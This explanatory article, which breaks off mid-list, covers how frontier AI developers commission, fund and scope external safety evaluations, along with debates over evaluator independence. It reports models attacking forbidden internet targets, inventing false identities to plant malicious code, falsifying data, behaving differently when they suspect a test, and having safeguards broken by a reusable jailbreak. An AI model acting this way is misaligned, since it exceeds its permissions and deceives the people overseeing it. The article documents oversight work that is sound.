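# How AI developers commission and combine external safety evaluations, and what is left unexamined

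## What external safety evaluations are and who carries them out

An external safety evaluation is an assessment of an AI model, its safeguards or its developer's safety practice by people the developer does not employ. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models commission such evaluations, usually shortly before they release a model. The evaluators include government institutes, nonprofits and commercial firms. Most specialise, so a single model may go through half a dozen separate reviews, each with its own questions and deadline.

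GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a recent example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, covers work by five named evaluators and four unnamed private firms. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Evaluator | What it examined | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Whether instructions hidden in outside content can hijack the model | Estimated attack success of 8.5% within 15 attempts (Sol: 27.0%) |
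| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Rule-breaking in simulated cybersecurity tests; sabotage of safety research; ability to hide reasoning | Attacks on forbidden or unmentioned internet targets in some runs; no unprompted sabotage of research |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage in six simulated settings | In one setting, falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (Sol: 36 of 100) |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and tasks; refusal of harmful biology requests | Its highest scores yet on two virology tests; safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should refuse |
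| Irregular | Attacks on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 challenges solved (Sol: 34); none of the seven hardest |
| Four private firms | Jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get past the safeguards | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria |

The evaluators attached warnings to several of these results. Apollo had three days to test Astra, including two with high-throughput access to a version with a visible chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In 41.1% of samples at one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low misbehaviour rates it found were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. UK AISI did not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra through multi-step tasks, and made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall.

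### What evaluators examine

An evaluation of dangerous capabilities measures what someone can get a model to do if they try hard. The usual subjects are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and long stretches of work without human help. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after about a year of testing, describes the British institute's methods. The quickest is a set of questions that another model grades. Agent tasks take longer. In a "capture the flag" challenge, for instance, the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. Experts also probe models by hand, which is known as red teaming. In "uplift" studies, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. The institute warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, because these tests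 do not mirror how people use a model.

A model that can write malicious code may never do so unasked, so its tendency to misbehave is a separate question from its abilities. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, in a simulated job as research assistant at a frontier AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They also studied whether the models could tell a test from real use, since a model that can may behave well only while it thinks someone is checking. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, one underlying model sold with two levels of safeguards, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

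Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harm from a model, such as refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. Evaluators check whether they stop harmful requests and allow ordinary work. SecureBio found that Astra's safeguards allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests, compared with 99% for Sol, so Astra's higher refusal rate in the table came with slightly more blocking of harmless requests.

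Security is about whether someone could steal a model, or whether the model could escape its computing environment. OpenAI describes encryption and tighter access controls for Astra, but none of the reviews in the table examined them.

Finally, some evaluators look at the company's own practice, such as how it uses its models and whether it follows its safety rules. One is METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own. In late 2026, it estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), a figure it could not have reached by testing a model alone.

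### System cards, safety cases and the versions of a model

Most readers see these results in a system card, the report a developer writes and publishes with a model. The developer decides how to use what outsiders found. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low and added that METR's testing was consistent with that rating. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported UK AISI's tests on a simulated computer network alongside five of its own cybersecurity evaluations.

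A safety case is more demanding. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI Lab Watch's 2024 blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* proposed that developers either switch off each safeguard for the evaluator or make it an explicit part of the safety case. If a filter stays on and the developer makes no claim about its strength, a biologist's failure to get dangerous help shows very little, because a more skilled attacker might get past the filter.

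Evaluators also have to know which version of a model they are testing. Developers save versions, known as checkpoints, during training and may change the safeguards until just before release. SecureBio worked with several versions of Astra, including a "helpful-only" checkpoint without the usual refusals. Mowshowitz notes that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 rather than the one Anthropic released. UK AISI could not properly test the final safeguards for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that its own outside red-teaming had confirmed that they worked, but Transformer objected in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that this left the public with only the company's word.

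Developers often use new models internally before releasing them to the public. This carries risks because the models may have access to code, computing power and other models. OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra after the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which earlier OpenAI models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Astra had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and OpenAI restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available as a coding agent. OpenAI ran those checks itself. An external evaluation just before public release comes too late to inform the decision to use a model internally.

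### Kinds of evaluator

The field is small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026), Andrew Freedman estimated that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies.

Government institutes have knowledge that private evaluators mostly lack. Judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon requires knowing which steps are hard and who is attempting them, and much of that information is secret. UK AISI has tested frontier systems in areas that matter for national security and public safety since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists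 nine outside bodies that tested one developer's models, including CAISI, which tested cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and the safeguards around them.

The research organisations, most of them nonprofits, tend to specialise in one subject each. SecureBio covers biology. Apollo looks for strategic deception, in which a model misleads people to achieve some aim. METR began by asking whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own, and now also tests for sabotage and the ability to automate AI research. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. When anyone can download a model, METR can also assess it without the company's consent. METR's *How we recommend assessing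 risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of assessments, three of which are labelled "No company involvement". All three are of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR can assess an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic only if the company invites it to.

Commercial firms bring specialist staff and large stocks of test material. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a suite of challenges built on real systems, which the firm sorts by predicted difficulty to track change from one model to the next. During the tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, which Irregular then had to report to the products' makers. The four unnamed firms that attacked Astra's safeguards used a testing connection, unavailable to ordinary users, that showed which layer had blocked an attempt. They had also learned OpenAI's policies and grading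 criteria by working with it on several launches. This knowledge makes them efficient, but it may also lead a firm to search mainly for what those criteria count.

Rival developers can evaluate each other's models, and they have the largest test suites and the most practice at getting full performance out of a model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which refused to answer up to 70% of the time on questions designed to provoke factual errors. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to go along with simulated misuse; o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better. Both companies published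 their findings that August. Because the models were already public, the tests could not affect the decision to release them, and competitors have good reason not to show each other unreleased products.

### Why developers ask outsiders, and what outsiders cannot replace

Companies know their models best, and some people inside them doubt that outsiders add much. A commenter on the AI Lab Watch post recalled someone at one developer saying that external evaluators were "very slow" and that the company was far better at drawing out its models' abilities. This is hearsay, but OpenAI's testing of Astra gives it some support. One measured part of the company's automated attacks on Astra's safeguards used about 200,000 GPU-hours, and its internal testers could read the model's chain of thought and the safeguard policies.

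UK AISI supports external evaluation because a company that tests its own product has a conflict of interest, including when it chooses which risks to test for. An independent evaluator can check the company's claims, find weaknesses the company missed and help governments prepare for future developments. The institute adds that evaluation is a young science and improves when several groups study the same problem in different ways.

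OpenAI gave the model Astra very hard hacking challenges and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area, which Astra never attacked. UK AISI also gave it hard hacking challenges, but in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), in some cases inventing false identities to slip malicious code into an open-source project. With an explicit ban, the number fell to 2 of 500. UK AISI does not yet know how far Astra acted this way because it suspected it was in a simulation, so the 12% may overstate the danger in real use. Still, the result of OpenAI's test would have been a poor guide to Astra's behaviour in UK AISI's simulation.

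Only the developer can run some evaluations. To estimate how Astra would behave in daily use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, and counted 34 serious lapses for Astra and 73 for Sol. An evaluator with a few days of access and no record of those tasks could not have run that comparison. Apollo could not read Sol's chain of thought, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 instead when it compared how often the models noticed a test.

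An outside evaluation cannot certify a model as safe. UK AISI considers the science too immature for that, and it does not claim that its methods get as much out of a model as a determined user could. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative about settings other than those tested.

Limited time makes this worse. UK AISI tests in tiers, starting with light, automated tests that take a few days, or a week or two with quality checks and reporting. If these turn up something worrying, the institute spends another one to two weeks on tests with more manual work. For the most serious cases, it spends several weeks on full expert red teaming and sometimes studies with human participants. It does not know how often the light tests miss problems that the slower ones would find. Apollo had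 three days to test Astra, and SecureBio had four business days.

### From informal pilots to embedded evaluation

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and founded the group that became METR, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop these tests. The group, then called ARC Evals, examined GPT-4 and Claude in informal pilots in early 2023. That year the leading American developers also promised the White House they would submit their models to external red teaming, and Britain set up its institute. People expected more from the evaluations than the methods could yet deliver, and METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME in early 2024 that "the evals are not ready."

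Access was also a problem. In 2024 AI Lab Watch complained that companies were hardly using external evaluators. METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023, and AI Lab Watch could find only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an evaluator before release. In that case, Google DeepMind gave the British institute a version with its safety training in place and did not let the institute train it further. The companies did point to external red teaming, but AI Lab Watch considered that much weaker, because a handful of subject experts might each spend about ten hours with a model, whereas a specialist evaluator brings standardised tests that took some 10,000 hours to build.

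METR's own list supports the complaint, as it has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024. It then has eleven assessments done in partnership with a company from August 2024 to September 2026. Governments meanwhile formalized their arrangements. In 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to work together, and that August OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

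The 2024 complaint no longer holds in its original form, at least for the largest American developers. Evaluators now see many models before release, and some get the deeper access the post asked for. SecureBio, for example, received a helpful-only checkpoint. But short notice is still common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems are capable of, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice that they can test a model before its release.

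In the newest form, embedded evaluation, outsiders work inside the company and can see some or all of what employees see. Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, in mid-September 2026, and OpenAI later arranged four embedded assessments. This access could let outsiders examine internal deployment and day-to-day safety practice, which they cannot do by testing a model for a few days before its release.

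## Choosing the evaluators, paying them and keeping them independent

Evaluators need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, so the developer in effect chooses who will judge it. Reuters reported in October 2026 that experts see this as a concern for independence (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results, and can report what they find without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing power, data or money. The definition also requires that evaluators be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep working over time. An organisation does not meet it if it relies on access that a company can end at will, even if it publishes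 freely.

### How developers choose

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, described its members' practices in a 2025 report on third-party assessments. Members look for work that is "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose", and the Forum believes few organisations can do it.

An assessor's suitability depends on the job. Some assessors check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, confirm that a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon and not just general knowledge of microbes, or trace the argument from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe. Rerunning a hacking test takes a cybersecurity specialist who can also handle the statistics, while reviewing a whole safety argument takes experience with such arguments and enough independence to challenge the developer's assumptions. Other assessors use their own methods, including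 attacks on the safeguards, to test whether the developer's conclusions hold.

Developers also hire outsiders for specialist knowledge they don't have in-house or for extra staff during busy periods. The Forum acknowledges that this work has less to do with checking safety claims. A firm that does it well may therefore be the wrong choice to judge the developer's conclusions.

Members also consider how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability. The Forum suggests that a targeted check of the developer's work may be enough for a model far below that level, while a model near it might need independent testing as well. But the developer decides how close the model is, largely from its own tests. If those tests underestimate the model's capability, the developer may commission too little outside work.

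In October 2026, Anthropic set out four conditions for evaluators of frontier models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Expertise includes the ability to tell when an evaluation has failed, for instance because the model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that an independent evaluator holds no stake in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. Outsiders can bring expertise and independence, but only Anthropic can grant them access and the freedom to publish.

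Criteria like these show what a developer generally wants from evaluators. Judging a particular choice also requires knowing whether the developer held an open call or approached one organisation, which candidates it turned down, and who declined its terms. A system card lists the evaluators who took part, so it would not normally mention one that rejected the terms. This omission matters because Reuters has reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in negotiations. Reuters also names Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as an organisation in talks with Anthropic.

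Funders of evaluation research sometimes choose grantees more openly than developers choose evaluators. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited anyone to apply for grants to improve capability evaluations, published the closing date and usual grant size, and warned that it would hold for-profit applicants to a higher standard. A developer could publish the same kind of information about how it chooses evaluators without revealing anything about its models.

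### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic. Six days later the company announced that Accenture would do some of this work, in the first embedded evaluation partnership. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads that work. Faculty was a British startup with about 400 staff and close ties to the British government when Accenture agreed to buy it in January, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026).

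Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists the embedded evaluators' tasks as evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. With employee-like access, the evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk directly to staff. Anthropic expects them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and to look for blind spots. It says many details are unsettled, including what information the evaluators should see and how they should report. Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models.

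Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for AI safety evaluations, but this forecast doesn't show the price of an audit. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic also pays for Accenture's work directly, although it believes that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Until then, it plans to use different arrangements for different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. The agreement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can do the same work for other developers.

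Accenture already had a large business built on Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). Amodei called the arrangement Anthropic's largest deployment ever, because tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Anthropic's coding tool (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, they could damage a product that their colleagues sell and use.

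NPR found that neither company acknowledged or addressed this conflict in its press release. When NPR asked for comment, Accenture pointed to the press releases and Anthropic did not respond.

Accenture made a similar deal with OpenAI a few days before its deal with Anthropic (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). Having both as partners may give Accenture less reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but it still gains when businesses trust frontier models enough to buy them.

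The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) use the case in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* to argue that financial dependence undermines oversight. Andersen's consulting fees came from Enron itself, whereas much of Accenture's income from Claude presumably comes from the businesses that adopt it. But Accenture, the evaluator's parent company, still has a commercial interest in the product being evaluated, and Anthropic also pays for the evaluation.

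### Ways of paying for an evaluation

Who pays affects what an evaluator stands to lose by publishing bad news. The table sets out the main possibilities.

| Source of support | Example | Main incentive or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | Accenture's work for Anthropic | The evaluator wants the client to hire it again |
| Free model access and computing from the developer | METR's work with several companies | The evaluator wants to stay on good terms |
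| Philanthropy | Donations to METR | Grants run out, and donors may have interests of their own |
| A fund pooled by several developers | A 2025 proposal | No single client to please, but the industry still supplies the money |
| Government | UK AISI | Budgets and priorities can change with the government |

Fees are a particular threat to the independence of small evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie point out that an organisation with a few large clients cannot easily afford to lose one, and that research on financial auditing has found a bias towards results that suit management. Assessors may also have personal conflicts of interest. They may still own shares in a developer where they used to work, because staff often have to wait before selling their equity, or they may hope for a job at a company they are assessing.

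An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on the developer for access. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but treat credits from a provider, which the provider can withdraw, as only partly so. They also draw on Meredith Whittaker's earlier argument that researchers who rely on industry resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even when nobody censors them. This pressure affects every evaluator that wants to see a company's next unreleased model, including government institutes that test under voluntary agreements.

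An evaluator funded by philanthropy is more independent of developers but less certain of its future. Open Philanthropy expected most grants in its 2025 call to be between $200,000 and $5 million and to last six months to two years. A team that relies on such grants has to keep raising money while the models it tests change every few months. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the field.

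They propose a common fund instead. Each leading company would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On their 2025 figures, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, close to what a large American company pays for its financial audit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so a company could not reward a lenient assessor with another contract. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set the entry requirements and draw on advice from industry and civil society. Assessors who work with a single company would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

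The proposal covers both how evaluators are selected and how they are paid, which Anthropic's support for pooled funding does not do by itself. If developers paid into a common fund but each picked its own evaluator, evaluators would still have reason to please the developers. If the fund were voluntary, a developer that disliked the results could also stop paying. Rotating evaluators works only if there are enough qualified ones to take over.

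If the government funds an evaluator, the developer doesn't control the evaluator's budget, but the government may not want strict oversight either. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports, for instance, that President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. A government institute's reports are most credible when the institute can publish findings that its own ministers dislike.

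### METR's funding rules and its critics

METR is funded by donations and goes further than most evaluators by accepting no money from AI companies or their executives. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments.

METR has also disclosed several ties to AI companies. In one report, it wrote that its work with unreleased models and its free use of company products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies." Its offices are in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Some people directly involved in the evaluation covered by that report had close personal relationships with company staff. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and says it discloses any conflict it cannot remove from an assessment.

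These ties come partly from the skills the work requires. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has said that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model and built its safeguards. To judge those arguments, METR needs people who might otherwise work at a frontier developer, and it competes with the developers to hire them. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before advising the British government on AI evaluations, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess.

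David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's ban on money from companies and their executives only partly addresses this concern, because it doesn't cover outside investors. An outside investor with a large share of Anthropic could gain or lose a great deal from a METR report.

METR's conduct in late 2026 offers some evidence of its independence. Over about 11 weeks, it examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR then reported that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's AI development. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would have had reason to soften that finding. Still, this is one case, and some investors may have welcomed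 the news that Anthropic's AI development was speeding up more than the company had reported.

### AEF-1 and the evaluators' open letter

Evaluators have tried to turn good practice into common rules. The main result is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, whose first version dates from December 4, 2025. The Forum describes itself as a network of independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest, according to *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce's page for the launch event. The standard's authors include Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), so staff at the evaluators helped write the rules that their employers now report against.

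AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues group its conditions under access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. Evaluators should at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally to examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power and time to explore and repeat tests thoroughly. They should decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. Evaluators also answer a checklist of questions based on these conditions and publish it with their findings. In its checklist for GPT-6 Astra, for example, SecureBio compared its four days of testing with the standard's guidance that an evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

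Under section 2.2 of the standard, the company that provides the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Under section 2.4, the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as shareholdings or staff who also work for the provider or a direct competitor. An evaluator with several conflicts can therefore meet section 2.4 by disclosing them to readers. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were among the first to adopt the standard.

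AEF-1 appeared before any developer had announced an embedded evaluation. On September 18, 2026, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want every frontier company to embed evaluators on at least five conditions:

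1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. No frontier AI company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment or reward depends on what they find.
2. Each company brings in several organisations with deep expertise in different risks, and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board, and the company can hold back only narrow categories of sensitive information, for a limited time.
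4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings or reasonable methods. Protection covers lawsuits, and funding continues even after bad news.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions to protect the data of customers and other third parties.

Accenture appears to fail the first condition, because its joint business group with Anthropic is surely "other significant commercial business". METR comes closer because it takes no fees, but its need for continued access is the kind of pressure the fourth condition is meant to relieve. The signatories name AEF-1 as an example of how to put such conditions into a standard, and add that far more work is necessary. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose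 AI models* records that the EU's AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

### Objections to AEF-1

The most detailed criticism of AEF-1 comes from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. In a blog post in late November 2026, Bak-Coleman argued that the Forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff who move between the two. People involved in the project responded by pointing to AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) then examined the standard and compared it with the rules of medical and scientific journals.

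One objection concerns former and future employers. The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no, as can someone who has just finished consulting for it or is considering a job offer from it. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

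- One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment that METR published in November 2026, yet METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that covered GPT-4o.
- Another researcher moved from OpenAI to METR and is credited in a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job.

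The wording of the question supports the objection. In AEF-1's defence, section 2.4 also has a general requirement to disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", which plainly include a pending job offer. Bak-Coleman's account of the job talks at Anthropic links to disclosures in METR's own report, so METR seems to have volunteered the information. But a checklist is useful because it prompts people to disclose things they might forget or prefer to leave out, and this one has no question about recent or future jobs.

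The rules on competitors' stakes are weaker still. Section 2.2 rules out control by the company whose system is under evaluation but does not mention control by a rival, so a company could in principle control the evaluator of a competitor's model without breaking that rule. AEF-1 does require evaluators to disclose equity that a competitor holds in them. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire. OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it the year before. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire. The open letter is stricter because it rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, though it might still allow a small shareholding.

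Medical organisations can limit the role of an expert with a conflict of interest, which goes further than disclosure but stops short of exclusion. On the panel for the heart guidelines that Bak-Coleman cites, a member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the relevant recommendations. An AI evaluator could similarly let a specialist with a conflict design tests while someone else interprets the results.

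Bak-Coleman also argues that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In an invented example, a father invests in his children's AI company and, through his charity, funds the organisation that evaluates it. The rule against control by the system provider would not apply to him, because he is only an investor. In the same example, a brother gives his shares to his sister before he founds the evaluator. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would reveal either arrangement. Nonprofit evaluators depend on donors, so a question about donors' holdings would fill an important gap, but it could be hard to answer because donors may hold shares through funds or keep their investments private.

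Future access is harder to regulate. An evaluator may soften a report in the hope of being invited to test the next model, even if nobody has made a threat. AEF-1 covers the conditions of a single evaluation, so an evaluator could satisfy all of them and still be influenced by the prospect of the next one. Disclosures such as METR's remark about cordial relations help a little but do not change the incentive. A remedy would have to come from outside the evaluation, such as a contract that guarantees access to several future models whatever the evaluator finds, or a law that gives evaluators a right of access.

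The shortage of experts is the best argument for tolerating some ties between evaluators and developers. If the rules excluded everyone who had worked for a frontier developer in the past four years, evaluators would lose many of the people who understand current training methods. But the shortage does not justify failing to disclose their former jobs. Most of the changes that Bak-Coleman's examples call for would require evaluators to add only a few lines to a report.

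### How much evaluation the field can supply

The few dozen organisations in the field face growing demand. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document at the White House in which they promised, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices.

Embedded evaluation needs especially many staff because it produces so much to read. METR has six people inside Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, whereas METR's six must keep up with internal risk reviews, training records and incident reports while also designing their own tests. Krell had not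 seen METR's work at Anthropic and was drawing on experience of security audits, where a small team finds real problems in the areas it reaches and leaves the rest unexamined. Faculty had far more staff, about 400 at the time of the purchase, but that figure covers the whole business, not only evaluators.

Funding is as uneven as staffing. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest an average of $200 million a year, 40 times the largest typical grant in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. If the spending goes ahead, a firm with commercial ties to developers could grow much faster than nonprofits that refuse developers' money. Anthropic has said it will also support other funding arrangements, but METR was to pay for its own part in embedded evaluation.

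Because the field is small, competing developers also rely on the same evaluators. METR has worked with five of them. SecureBio tested Astra for OpenAI and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. UK AISI tests models from both companies. A specialist who sees several developers' models can compare them and notice when one company's safeguards are unusually weak. But if SecureBio's tests miss a dangerous biological skill, they may miss it at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations.

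Evaluators who work for several developers can also be given less access. By default, Anthropic does not share the architecture of its models with METR's embedded team, partly because the evaluators may also work for other companies and the details could leak. Within METR, colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing. These barriers protect trade secrets but also make it harder for METR to apply what it learns at one developer when it examines another.

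Adding more organisations would help only if they could run evaluations themselves. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding or model access were at most partly independent. They found a similar division of labour in three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes, where the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labelling data to designing tasks on fraud and phishing, but the published records do not show it running a model.

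## Agreeing what one review will cover, with what access and in how much time

Once a developer and an evaluator agree to work together, they first have to settle which claim the review will examine, because the form of the review, the model version, the access and the time all depend on it. Developers have the final say on most of these terms, since they own the model and set its release date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

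### The claim

No test can show that a model is safe in general, so an evaluator needs a narrower claim to test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts most claims into three groups: what a model can do when testers try hard, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how it compares with other models. The claim determines the right harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake.

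To find out what a model can do, evaluators need the best harness and the largest token budget that a capable user could reasonably have. UK AISI raised the budget for its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. Stopping at 10 million would have understated what the model could do, and even the higher score is only a lower bound.

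To compare models, the tasks, scoring and budget have to be the same for each one. METR does this when it estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. When METR added tasks and changed its testing software, it retested models to keep their scores comparable.

To support a claim about safeguards, a review has to test them with attacks as strong as those the developer is worried about. UK AISI's experts found a single jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across the harmful cybersecurity requests OpenAI had given them. They then built a harness that reused the jailbreak at every step, even after the safeguards had blocked an attempt. A test with simpler prompts could have missed this weakness, and passing it would have shown only that the safeguards stop simple attacks.

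The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. OpenAI's embedded evaluations mainly test for misalignment. In September 2026, the company published four areas for outside evaluators to examine and seven principles for their work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

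Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert work by a model against its developer:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
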